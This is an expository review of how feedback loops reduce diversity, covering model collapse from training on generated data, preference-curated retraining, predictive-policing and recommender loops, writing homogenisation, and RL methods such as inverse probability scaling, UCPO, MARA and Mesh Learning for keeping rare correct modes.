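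In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the first prominent demonstration that retraining generative models on their own outputs damages them. Training indiscriminately on generated content made the tails of the original distribution disappear in language models and in two simpler kinds of generative model. They called this "model collapse" and described the defects as irreversible. The term is broader than mode collapse, since a model can also drift away from the real data as it narrows.

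### Replacing data or keeping it

The 37 per cent figure assumes that each new dataset replaces the last. Suppose instead that developers start with n real examples, keep everything, and add n generated samples per round. When the pool holds k batches, the newest batch is only 1/k of it, and the proportional loss from adding that batch is 1/(nk²) instead of 1/n. These losses shrink so fast that their total is finite. In the long run, the fraction of the original diversity that survives is

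sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

which is 98.4 per cent for n = 100 and 84 per cent for n = 10. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, cite the same limit from Kazdan and colleagues for the variance of a bell curve that is refitted every round. If each round's data replace the last, the variance of that curve shrinks to zero.

Keeping old data therefore protects well against drift because it reduces the influence of each new batch, but this doesn't help if every batch is biased in the same direction.

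### Selecting the best outputs

People seldom share a random sample of a model's outputs. Some image generators produce four pictures per request, and only the one the user picks may enter a later training set. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model this as a choice among K candidates, where each candidate's chance of being picked is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The next model trains only on the picked candidates.

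When K is large, each round multiplies every output's probability by the exponential of its reward and rescales. After t rounds, the result is exactly the RLHF optimum with β = 1/t, without a fitted reward model or a penalty. After 100 rounds, a reward gap of 0.1 between two equally common outputs produces the same 22,000-fold difference as β = 0.01 did earlier. With only four candidates and a gap this small, selection is about three quarters as strong, and the difference after 100 rounds is about 1,800-fold.

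The main theorem is that the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. The probability of all other outputs falls to zero, while outputs tied for the highest reward keep their original ratio, as they do under the natural gradient. The proof assumes unlimited samples, a model that can fit any distribution, and fixed preferences. It also assumes that the starting model gives the highest reward level some probability, which is not true if quality varies continuously and a single image is best. In that case, Ferbach and colleagues still prove that the average reward approaches its maximum and its variance approaches zero. With finite samples, drift would also change the ratio between the outputs tied for best.

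*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports the predicted shift in an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Over repeated rounds of selection and retraining, the model generated more and more aeroplanes, the class the simulated users liked best.

Selection can narrow the output even when its purpose is quality control. Qiao and colleagues consider how institutions such as hospitals might filter generated records by comparing them with their own patients, so that a record typical elsewhere looks like an error. In their model, developers repeatedly fit a bell curve to a growing pool of data, adding only the generated samples closest to a local target. They prove that the curve's average moves to the target and its variance falls to zero, even though the original real data stays in the pool.

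The decline follows a power law, fast at first and slower later. For example, if the curve is already centred on the target and the filter keeps the closest half of the samples, those samples have only 14 per cent of the curve's variance. After 100 rounds, about 2 per cent of the original variance is left, whereas accumulation without filtering would have kept nearly all of it. The theorem assumes bell curves, a starting point near the target and no fresh real data, so these rates are not forecasts for language models. The cause of the failure is more general, since the original data become an ever smaller part of the pool. In Qiao and colleagues' experiments, filtering against a reference that several institutions built together, without sharing records, reduced the loss.

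### How much real data is enough?

Without selection, a modest supply of fresh real data is enough to bring a model closer to the real distribution. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a language model that retrains each round on a mixture of real text and its own latest output. Each round multiplies the gap between the model's distribution and the real one by the share of the data that is generated. If that share is 90 per cent, the gap falls to a tenth of its original size in 22 rounds.

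The share of real data can decline over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove the whole gap, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum, permanently leave half of it.

Keeping old data limits drift, but it also preserves early mistakes, which greatly slows this correction. If developers keep everything and a tenth of each addition is real, the gap shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds. Each tenfold reduction in the gap then takes ten billion times as many rounds.

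Hardt assumes unlimited data in every round, which excludes drift. Real examples also help in the earlier drift calculation. If each round has 100 samples and an average of one is real, the chance that two outputs differ settles at 66 per cent of its value in the real data, instead of falling to zero. With ten real examples, it settles at 95 per cent.

Selection is harder to offset because it pushes in the same direction every round. For two outputs that are equally common in the real data, the table shows the long-run probability of the one people like less. It assumes that people choose among many candidates and that samples are unlimited.

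| Real share of each round's data | Reward gap of 0.1 | Reward gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 31% | 8% |
| 50% | 48% | 33% |

Real data prevent extinction here but do not restore the even split. They may help less against deliberate manipulation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* tested attacks that flipped a fifth of the preference labels and found that mixing in a limited amount of real data failed to defend the model.

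The table also assumes that people's tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets tastes change with exposure to the model's outputs. With selection alone, the single item that starts with an advantage then becomes dominant. With a large enough share of reference data, the system instead settles into the same equilibrium wherever it starts.

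## Loops through users and records

Patrol software and recommenders can bias their own training data without generating any of it, because their choices affect what gets recorded.

### The Pólya urn

The standard simple model of such a loop is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, we draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same colour. Each red draw makes red more likely next time, but neither colour takes over. The share of red balls settles at some value, and every value between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely.

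The share settles because old balls stay in the urn. Each new ball is a smaller part of a growing total, so chance affects the share less over time, as it does in retraining that keeps old data. Starting with more balls also limits the effect of chance. An urn that starts with ten balls of each colour ends up between 29 and 71 per cent red about 95 times in 100.

One colour takes over completely only if reinforcement is more than proportional. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour depends on the square of its number of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the first colour drawn has a 54 per cent chance of coming up in every later draw. If that run breaks, after some point one colour is still drawn every time. In the ordinary urn, the chance of an unbroken run is only 2 per cent over 100 draws and tends to zero. The softmax updates in the experiment by Lochab and colleagues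 were more than proportional, so even an equal start ended in collapse instead of a random mix.

### Patrols and recorded crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses the urn to model software that assigns patrols. In the simplest version, one officer covers two districts and each ball represents a recorded crime. Every day the software sends the officer to one district, with a probability equal to that district's share of the records. If the officer finds a crime there, the software adds it to the records, but any crime in the other district goes unrecorded that day.

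If a visit is equally likely to turn up a crime in either district, the process is a standard Pólya urn, except that visits that find no crime leave the urn unchanged. The patrols settle into a split that depends on the initial records and early luck, so the software never detects that the districts are alike.

Suppose a visit finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in the first district and 11 per cent in the second. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each district's share of crime, which here means a split of 48 to 52. They prove that the second district's share of patrols instead tends to 100 per cent. As with the natural gradient under unequal rewards, the log-ratio of the two districts' records in the urn grows, on average, in proportion to the difference in rates. This would be fine for finding the busiest district, but it is wrong for dividing patrols in proportion to crime.

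The proof gives no timescale, and in the pure urn the process is very slow. Starting from an even split, the first district's records must grow about 58-fold before the patrols reach 60 to 40, and about 3.5-billion-fold before they reach 90 to 10. The process is much faster if old records are discarded. If 1 per cent of records expire each day, and there are enough patrols for random variation to average out, the split reaches 90 to 10 in a little over six years.

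The researchers used that expiry rate in a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California. Dividing officers between two regions in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7 per cent of them to the region with more crime, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending all of them there.

Crimes that residents report enter the records regardless of where police patrol, which weakens the loop. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and residents report crime at its true rate, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the second district in the 10 and 11 per cent example 53.6 per cent of patrols, compared with the correct 52.4. The busier Oakland region gets 59.9 per cent. Reports therefore reduce runaway feedback to a modest overshoot, but only if residents of both districts are equally willing to call the police.

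Their correction discards some of the crimes that patrols find. If 90 per cent of visits go to the first district, the software keeps only 10 per cent of the crimes found there and 90 per cent of those found in the second. Out of 1,000 visits, 900 go to the first district and find 90 crimes, of which 9 stay in the data. The other 100 visits find 11 crimes, of which 9.9 stay on average. The ratio of 9 to 9.9 matches the ratio of the true crime rates, as it would at any other split. Weighting each record by the inverse of the visit probability would have the same effect without discarding data.

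In simulations, the corrected urn settled on the right split. The researchers also tested PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other cities have used, by training a copy of its algorithm on the previous 180 days of records. Without filtering, the predictions varied widely from run to run, but with filtered records they fluctuated around the correct ratio.

The correction adjusts for where officers go, but not for what they notice or choose to record there. If officers record a larger share of offences in one district, the data stay biased, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might then fail. The researchers studied the feedback loop only in simulation, not in a real police force.

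### Diversity per user and across users

A recommender has the same kind of loop, but it serves many users, so diversity within each user and diversity between users can change separately. Suppose a service has four users and four items.

| What the users consume | Items per user | Items in demand overall | Overlap between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a different item | 1 | 4 | None |
| All have the same two items | 2 | 2 | Complete |
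| All have all four items | 4 | 4 | Complete |

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives a move from the first row to the second as an example. That move doubles each person's variety and halves the variety of total demand. A move from the third row to the first cuts each person's variety to a quarter, leaves total demand as even as before, and makes the users completely different from one another.

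### Simulated audiences

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) isolated the effect of the loop by comparing recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained at every step. The 100 simulated users had fixed tastes, and each chose one item per step, influenced by taste and by the item's rank in the recommendations. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the benchmark was an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes.

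After a single round of training, each user's choices overlapped slightly more with those of the most similar other user than they did under the benchmark, but this extra overlap then faded. With constant retraining, it kept growing without making users better off. The extra overlap tended to be largest for users who got the least value from the recommendations. Overlap between users also did not determine how unevenly demand was spread across items, since two of the recommenders produced about the same overlap but one concentrated demand more.

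In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started with a million film ratings by 6,040 people and ran 20 rounds in which simulated users added recommended films to their profiles. With all three algorithms, the recommended films became more popular on average and covered less of the catalogue. Men had supplied 75 per cent of the original ratings. Women's profiles changed more than men's and moved towards the original overall mix of genres. However, the simulated users accepted films according to rank alone, so they couldn't reject a film because it didn't suit them.

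Exposure may also change what people like. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model a user whose interest in an item rises after a click and falls by the same amount if the user ignores it. At an interest of 0, the user clicks half the time, so interest stays level on average. At 1, the user clicks 73 per cent of the time and interest tends to climb, while at −1 it tends to fall. They prove that, under mild conditions of this kind, interest in any item the system keeps showing moves to an extreme, and the recommender controls only how fast. In a simulation with 100 items, five shown at a time, every recommender except a random one quickly narrowed to about five items.

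This result depends on clicks increasing the user's interest. For about half of the simulated items, clicks reduced it, as if the user grew tired of the item. Interest in such an item returns towards 0, although the paper claims that interest in every item goes to an extreme. A little random exploration sped up the narrowing by helping the system find the items with the strongest pull, and only larger amounts slowed it.

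Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, varied how often simulated users followed recommendations, from never to always. They started with real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening, and retrained eight recommenders every month for two simulated years. On Last.fm, users who relied more on recommendations spread their listening more evenly. On Amazon, individual users' purchases became only slightly more even, while total demand became more concentrated. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when demand is equal and approaches 1 when a few items get nearly all of it. With one recommender, it rose from 0.71 when users ignored recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. Another recommender, which suggests items similar to a user's past choices, increased both individual diversity and the diversity of total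 demand on Last.fm.

Barlacchi and colleagues also found that per-user diversity fell over time at every level of reliance on recommendations, and they attribute this to the feedback loop. But diversity fell even when nobody followed a recommendation, so recommendations can't be the whole cause. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40 per cent of the items they considered came from their own most frequent past choices, which builds habit into the simulation.

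The measure also tracks narrowing poorly. It is the Gini coefficient over the items a user has already tried, so trying new things can raise it. For example, a user who has played two artists five times each scores 0. If they then play eight new artists once each, the score rises to 0.36, which counts as lost diversity, even though the effective number of artists, calculated from entropy, has risen from 2 to 7.4.

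### Real audiences

Holtz and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on Spotify with 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks, one group saw ten podcasts chosen mainly on the basis of their music history, and the other saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. Personalised suggestions raised podcast streams by 28.9 per cent. Among people who streamed any podcasts, the diversity of categories each user played was 11.5 per cent lower with personalisation, while diversity across users was 6.0 per cent higher.

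Personalisation drew in people who would otherwise have played nothing, so the per-user figure may partly reflect a change in who was listening. The experiment also covers only one pass through the loop, because Spotify did not update the recommendations during that time.

Other experiments have found the opposite pattern. In one by Lee and Hosanagar, cited by Holtz and colleagues, recommendations maintained or increased the variety of each person's choices but made total demand less diverse. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes the same pattern in sales under collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar customers chose. Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to different measures, algorithms and settings. The comparison groups probably matter too. The control group in the experiment by Holtz and colleagues saw a list of popular podcasts,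 which already steers people towards the same choices, so personalisation had plenty of room to make listeners' choices differ.

An audit of Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, comes closer to observing a live loop. In *PersonaAct* (2026), simulated users with two different personas opened new accounts and interacted with the videos the platform recommended. Over 800 interactions, the variety of recommended content fell by 20 per cent for one persona and 40 per cent for the other. The loop was closed because the platform adapted to the users' behaviour. But the audit covered only two personas, and we would expect some narrowing on any new account as the platform gathers data about the user's preferences.

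*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) reports a closed loop involving real users. A short-video platform ran a campaign of sleep reminders to reduce late-night use, but late-night engagement rose by 14.75 per cent, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo suggests that the campaign revealed demand for the promoted content that ordinary use would not have shown, and that the recommender then updated its policy. The study measured engagement, not diversity, but if this explanation is right, the recommender had been underrating content that people wanted because it had too little evidence about that content.

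### Shared writing tools

Writing tools can have a similar effect, making people's writing more alike when many of them use the same few models. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which some writers received story ideas from a language model. Readers rated their stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But the stories were also more similar to one another than stories by people working alone. Ratings of single works cannot detect this loss of diversity. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that AI and people perform about equally well on creative tasks on average, but equal scores don't show whether their works are equally varied.

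Variety within each work can rise at the same time. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports another experiment, in which the average number of genres per story rose from 3.45 without AI to 4.07 in the group that gave it the most creative work. But as the AI's role grew, the stories relied more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime, and less on personal experience.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewriting by language models reduces the variance of writing complexity by 21 to 50 per cent. The paper covers more than 880,000 texts, but most belong to a separate observational study. The reduction was measured in a controlled test, in which three models polished 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT's release. In most cases the texts became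 more alike in complexity, though their meaning barely changed. The exceptions include Llama 3's grammar corrections of the abstracts, which raised the variance by 23 per cent.

Rewriting also removed clues about the authors. When classifiers guessed authors' age groups, their score on a standard accuracy measure fell from 0.351 for the original texts to 0.260 for the rewritten ones, close to the 0.244 expected from random guessing.

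The observational study followed Reddit stories, local news and research abstracts over several years. In all three, variance declined after ChatGPT's release relative to the earlier trend, though in the abstracts it was already falling. Sourati and colleagues describe both an immediate drop and a sustained decline, but the immediate drop was statistically significant only in local news, the one source where estimated AI use did not predict later variance. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but other changes in how people write could also explain the decline.

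Models may narrow what people read as well as how they write. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes a test of 27 models on 155 topics, with 200 differently worded prompts per topic. Even the model with the most varied answers gave at least 18.7 per cent less varied information than a Google search.

Each of these experiments follows a single pass from a model to a text, so none shows a full loop, in which people's later language also shapes later models. There is some evidence that models influence people even when they aren't using a writing tool. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research showing that words ChatGPT favours became abruptly more common in spontaneous speech within two years of its release.

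### What personalisation preserves

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models the whole loop mathematically. Each writer has a fixed preferred style, and at every step their writing moves part of the way towards a mixture of that preference and the language model's style. The weight on the language model's style is the writer's conformity. Writers may all share a language model that never changes, share one that keeps retraining on their text, or each have a personal version that learns partly from their own text.

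Suppose two writers could use a certain phrase or a synonym. One prefers the phrase 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, while the model starts at 90 per cent. If conformity is 0.5, the model's formulas give these long-run rates:

| Writing tool | First writer | Second writer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Shared and fixed | 85% | 55% | 30 |
| Shared and retrained | 65% | 35% | 30 |
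| Personal, two thirds of new data from the writer | 72.5% | 27.5% | 45 |
| Personal, all new data from the writer | 80% | 20% | 60 |

If all writers conform equally, retraining on their text changes the common style but doesn't narrow the differences between them any more than a fixed model does. The writers keep their original preferences, which continue to add variety to the data, whereas models retrained on generated text lose diversity. The calculation also has no sampling noise, so there is no drift. In simulations with 100 writers who conformed to different degrees, the retrained model left less diversity than the fixed one. With personal models, average divergence between writers rose from 0.057 without personal feedback to 0.171 with only personal feedback. The simulations were not fitted to real writers, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of its effect.

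Thejaswi and colleagues also ask how much writers would choose to conform to a fixed shared model. In their example, a writer who adopts the standard style writes more clearly but makes everyone else less distinctive by comparison. If the reward for sounding standard has a weight of 3, and the rewards for staying close to one's own style and for differing from others each have a weight of 1, writers choose a conformity of two thirds. A conformity of one half would be best for the group and would leave 2.25 times as much diversity. Doshi and Hauser describe their story experiment as a similar social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from AI ideas while the range of stories narrows.

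Personalisation works so well in this model because the writers' preferences never change. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, where exposure changes what a person likes, a system that adapts to one user can drive that user's interests to extremes. On Spotify, personalisation made listeners differ more from one another, but each listened to a narrower range of podcasts. A personal writing tool could likewise keep writers distinct while narrowing each writer's range, which the monoculture model rules out by assumption.

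## Which feedback restores diversity

Four conditions matter for feedback to bring back a good mode that has become rare. The system must still produce the mode now and then. The judge must be able to tell it from a rare error. The reinforcement a mode receives must weaken as the mode becomes common. Part of the signal must come from outside the system's own outputs. Ordinary RLVR has an outside answer key and usually a reliable judge, but its reward for a correct method doesn't depend on how common that method is.

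### Dividing the reward by frequency

A frequency-dependent reward falls as an output becomes more common. Sinha and colleagues propose a simple version, inverse probability scaling, which divides an outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it.

Under the softmax update, a draw of output i raises i's logit by (1 − p_i) times the reward, and a draw of any other output lowers it by p_i times that output's reward. Once we divide every reward by its output's probability, draws of i contribute r_i(1 − p_i) on average, because they occur with probability p_i and earn r_i/p_i. Draws of the other outputs contribute −p_i times the sum of their original rewards. Together these give

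r_i − p_i × S

where S is the sum of the original rewards over all possible outputs. The factor that made common outputs grow faster has cancelled. The logit stops moving when p_i equals r_i/S, so each output's share is proportional to its reward. Rewards of 1, 1 and 0 lead to shares of one half, one half and zero.

In the example where the correct outputs A and B have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 and the wrong output C has 0.3, the ordinary update changes the logits at rates of 0.15, 0.06 and −0.21. With scaling, the rates are 0, 0.6 and −0.6, so B catches up with A while C falls.

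Sinha and colleagues show that the reward-proportional distribution is stationary. We can also show that gradient flow approaches it from any softmax policy. The expression r_i − p_i × S is the slope, with respect to logit i, of the sum of r ln p over all outputs, and that sum's only peak is at the reward-proportional distribution. The objective as they write it, the average of r/p over the policy's outputs, equals S for every policy, so no policy can improve it. The method works because training treats the divisor as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. In effect, training fits the policy to a dataset in which each output appears in proportion to its reward.

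Repairing a nearly collapsed policy can reduce accuracy at first. Suppose two correct answers, A and B, have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.02, and an incorrect answer, C, has a probability of 0.08. Scaling sharply lowers A's probability, but B is too rare to absorb much of what A loses, so C's probability initially grows at about 55 per cent per unit of training time. Errors decline only after B has recovered.

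The probabilities are unknown in practice, so Sinha and colleagues estimate them from each outcome's frequency in the group of sampled answers. This fails when the group misses a mode. A mode with a probability of 5 per cent is absent from 66 per cent of groups of eight. If A accounts for the other 95 per cent, those groups contain only A, every answer gets the same reward, and the policy doesn't change. When the rare mode appears once, its frequency in the group is 12.5 per cent, so its reward is multiplied by 8 instead of the 20 that its true probability would give.

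Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have a known, finite set of valid answers, such as all the causal graphs consistent with some data. They measured the share of valid answers that appeared in a trained model's samples. Compared with GRPO, inverse probability scaling raised this share from 16.0 to 43.9 per cent on causal graphs, from 31.6 to 90.0 per cent on three-dimensional reconstructions, and from 9.5 to 60.7 per cent on Boolean programs. These gains are large, but the main results do not include pass@1.

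The causal-graph result also depended heavily on two settings, the group size and a floor on the estimated frequency that prevents extreme rewards. Across fifteen combinations, recovery ranged from 17.6 per cent to the headline figure of 43.9 per cent. With groups of eight, raising the floor from 0.1 to 0.2 lifted recovery from 27.5 to 42.0 per cent, even though the higher floor weakens the correction for an answer seen only once. With groups of 32, the same change cut recovery from 35.3 to 25.6 per cent. Sinha and colleagues describe a trade-off between bias and variance, but the pattern in the figures is not clear enough to predict a good setting for a new task.

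### The same group under different rules

Lochab and colleagues leave the reward alone and add a penalty for an uneven split among correct answers. Their objective is

ln Z − τ × KL(u, q)

where Z is the probability of a correct answer, q is the distribution among correct answers, u is an even distribution over the same answers, and τ sets the penalty's strength. For two methods with shares of 0.625 and 0.375, the divergence is 0.03. At 0.95 and 0.05 it is 0.83, and it grows without limit as a method disappears. Because the penalty ignores wrong answers, the only optimum is a policy that is always right and splits its answers evenly.

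The resulting training rule, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), keeps the total advantage that GRPO gives to a group's correct answers but divides it differently. It splits a fraction 1 − τ equally among those answers and the remaining τ in inverse proportion to their probabilities.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the reward so that the optimum under a KL penalty becomes even. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes every answer whose reward passes a threshold and picks as an anchor z the one that the reference model finds most likely. Each passing answer y then receives

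R(z) + β × (ln ref(z) − ln ref(y))

Substituting this reward into the earlier formula for the optimum cancels ref(y), so all passing answers become equally likely. The adjustment is tiny. At β = 0.001, an answer with one-ninth of the anchor's probability under the reference model gets 0.0022 of extra reward.

The table applies these rules to two groups of eight, using GRPO's normalisation throughout. One group has six As, one B and one wrong answer W, and the other has seven As and one B. In both cases, the policy and the reference model are assumed to favour A in the same ratio as the group does. τ is set to 0.2, as in the language-model experiments by Lochab and colleagues.

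| Rule | Each A | B | W | Each A, no errors | B, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0 | 0 |
| UCPO | +0.35 | +0.57 | −2.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverse probability scaling | −0.29 | +2.60 | −0.87 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| MARA, β = 0.001 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

Inverse probability scaling is the only rule here that reverses A's lead while errors remain. It does this by penalising a correct answer for being common and weakening the penalty on the wrong answer, so it can slow progress on accuracy.

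UCPO gives B more credit, but six As still receive more in total than one B, 2.08 against 0.57. A's lead therefore keeps growing, though 20 per cent more slowly than under GRPO. The stated objective would do better, since its gradient starts to favour B once accuracy exceeds 1 − τ, which is 80 per cent here. The practical rule differs because it reuses GRPO's advantages, which fall to zero when every answer is correct. Lochab and colleagues found that, in their policy with 20 possible outputs, larger values of τ kept the probabilities of the correct outputs nearly equal and left almost no probability on wrong ones. That is better than this calculation predicts, because even at τ = 1 the rule would at most stop the drift towards A.

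MARA's small bonus has little effect when a group of answers includes errors. When all the answers are correct, the bonus is the only difference between their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that difference up to the usual size of the training signal. This can push the model too far toward answers that were rare in the reference model, because their bonus stays the same even after they become common. In the intended objective, the KL penalty prevents this. For a passing answer, the bonus and KL penalty combine into a net penalty of β ln π(y), which rises with the answer's current probability. MARA is in effect an entropy bonus restricted to good answers, but it works as designed only if the algorithm keeps the bonus and the KL penalty on the same scale.

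### Gains and costs in language models

Lochab and colleagues trained models on 10,000 problems using several remedies, then compared the results on five mathematics benchmarks. One baseline adds an entropy bonus to the objective, and another adds entropy to each advantage. A third, pass@k training, rewards success by a set of answers instead of by each answer alone. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64 for two distilled DeepSeek models and for Qwen2.5-7B.

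| Training | 1.5B: @1 | @64 | 7B: @1 | @64 | Qwen2.5-7B: @1 | @64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 | 74.8 | 47.4 | 79.7 | 34.1 | 68.4 |
| Entropy bonus | 41.6 | 75.0 | 48.0 | 81.7 | 31.4 | 69.0 |
| Entropy in advantages | 40.1 | 75.5 | 46.4 | 83.1 | 32.1 | 72.4 |
| Pass@k training | 35.1 | 77.9 | 42.7 | 79.9 | 28.8 | 71.1 |
| UCPO | 39.7 | 78.3 | 47.6 | 83.3 | 33.9 | 73.2 |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO, while pass@1 fell by 2 points on the smallest model and barely changed on the other two. Pass@k training lowered pass@1 by 4.7 to 6.7 points, a much worse trade-off. However, UCPO's margin over the best competing method is often small, and its largest single gain over GRPO, 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, amounts to four problems out of 30. Under UCPO, 21.5% of the equations in a correct solution appeared in no other correct solution, compared with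 18.2% under GRPO.

GX-Chen and colleagues reused the task in which Qwen2.5-3B picks 1 or 2 at random, where all but one of the ordinary runs had ended with a single number. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often and still learned the required format. The results were more mixed on open-ended chat with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Ten answers fell into 4.14 distinct kinds with a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one, compared with 3.88 under RLOO, a similar algorithm without the adjustment. Only the forward version's gain is clearly outside the margin of error. Scores from a reward model not used in training also rose, from 1.28 under RLOO to 1.45 with the reverse penalty and 1.60 with the forward one. But variety in meaning, measured by embeddings, was 0.186 and 0.193 respectively, no better than RLOO's 0.192 and below the untrained model's 0.220. On their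 project page, GX-Chen and colleagues describe this pattern as improved diversity with no loss of quality, exactly as the theory predicts, but that description is too strong for the chat results.

MARA and inverse probability scaling have also improved searches for drug-like molecules, which aim to find many different high-scoring candidates. On one task with a reward threshold of 0.85, MARA raised the number found from 1,614 to 1,796, and inverse probability scaling raised it from 418 to 1,580. Both papers report using the same baseline algorithm, REINVENT, on the same task, but their baseline results differ almost fourfold, so the two methods cannot be ranked from these figures.

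### Telling a rare method from a rare mistake

An entropy bonus also favours outputs that are currently rare, whether or not they are correct. As shown earlier, the best policy under a bonus of weight τ gives each output a probability proportional to e^(r/τ). Suppose a problem has 3 correct outputs and a million wrong ones. At τ = 0.1, each correct output is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as a wrong one. The correct outputs have a combined weight of about 66,000, against 1,000,000 for the wrong ones, so the optimal policy is right only 6 per cent of the time.

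Halving τ to 0.05 raises this to 99.9 per cent, but the safe weight depends on how many wrong outputs exist. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 strings of 100 tokens, almost all of them nonsense. For correct answers to outweigh them, τ would have to be below about 0.0009, and smaller still for longer answers. Lochab and colleagues tried four weights between 0.0005 and 0.005 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The best raised average pass@64 on four sets of problems from 81.9 to 82.0 per cent, and the smallest lowered it to 80.3. They also point out that when a group contains only correct answers, the bonus is the only signal, and it pushes the policy towards wrong answers as readily as right ones.

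A KL penalty keeps the model from producing large amounts of nonsense. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* splits the penalty into an entropy bonus and a term favouring outputs that are likely under the reference model. *Advantage Matching* (2026) treats maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as the special case in which the reference model gives every output the same probability. A sensible reference model gives nonsense almost no probability, but it also preserves any imbalance between good methods. *SAGE* (2026) reviews methods that loosen the penalty and concludes that they can widen coverage but often destabilise training, invite exploitation of the reward, or lower pass@1.

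Frequency-dependent rewards need an accurate checker even more than ordinary rewards do. Suppose a checker always passes methods A and B, but also passes 1 per cent of the answers from each of 100 wrong modes. Each wrong mode then has an average reward of 0.01, and these rewards sum to 1. Inverse probability scaling would give the wrong modes a third of the total probability, whereas maximising the plain average reward would eliminate them. The scaling preserves every mode that earns any reward, so the checker's small errors add up across many modes.

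### Keeping rare methods in the sample

Reweighting can amplify a rare method only after the policy has produced it. Sampling more answers per group makes this more likely, but a method used in 5 per cent of answers is still absent from 19 per cent of groups of 32, and every extra answer takes more compute. Another solution is to prompt the model for each method explicitly, similar to prompting for a list in verbalized sampling.

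Huang and colleagues build this into training with a method called Mesh Learning. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes four short descriptions of possible approaches to each training problem, without calculations or answers. The model in training then attempts the problem with each description, so it samples all four approaches even if it would rarely choose some of them itself. After training, it receives no descriptions and proposes its own approach.

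Huang and colleagues use a penalty to keep the approaches growing by similar amounts. They measure each approach's growth as the average log-probability of its correct answers minus the same average under the reference model. They then apply a softmax to these growth figures and penalise the result's distance from an even split. If four approaches have grown by 2, 1, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. The penalty pushes down the approach above 0.25 and raises the other three, most strongly the one that hasn't grown. It has no effect if all four grow equally. Unlike UCPO and MARA, the penalty preserves the starting balance between approaches instead of trying to make them equally common.

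Mesh Learning improved accuracy averaged over four attempts, an estimate of pass@1, in all eight main comparisons. For Qwen3-4B, it reached 56.7 per cent on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3 for the best baseline, and 86.8 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 84.3. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gains ranged from 1.6 to 3.4 points. Pass@128 on the two AIME sets rose by about 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 29 to 33 points for Qwen3-4B.

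Extra hints from a stronger model could explain the gains, so Huang and colleagues also gave the descriptions to the baselines, which had no penalty. GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2026 stayed at 43.3 per cent for Qwen3-4B, and most other scores changed little or fell. This is good evidence that exposure to several methods is not enough when ordinary reinforcement can still favour one. The main comparisons don't include the penalty without the descriptions, so they don't show whether the penalty would work on the model's own samples.

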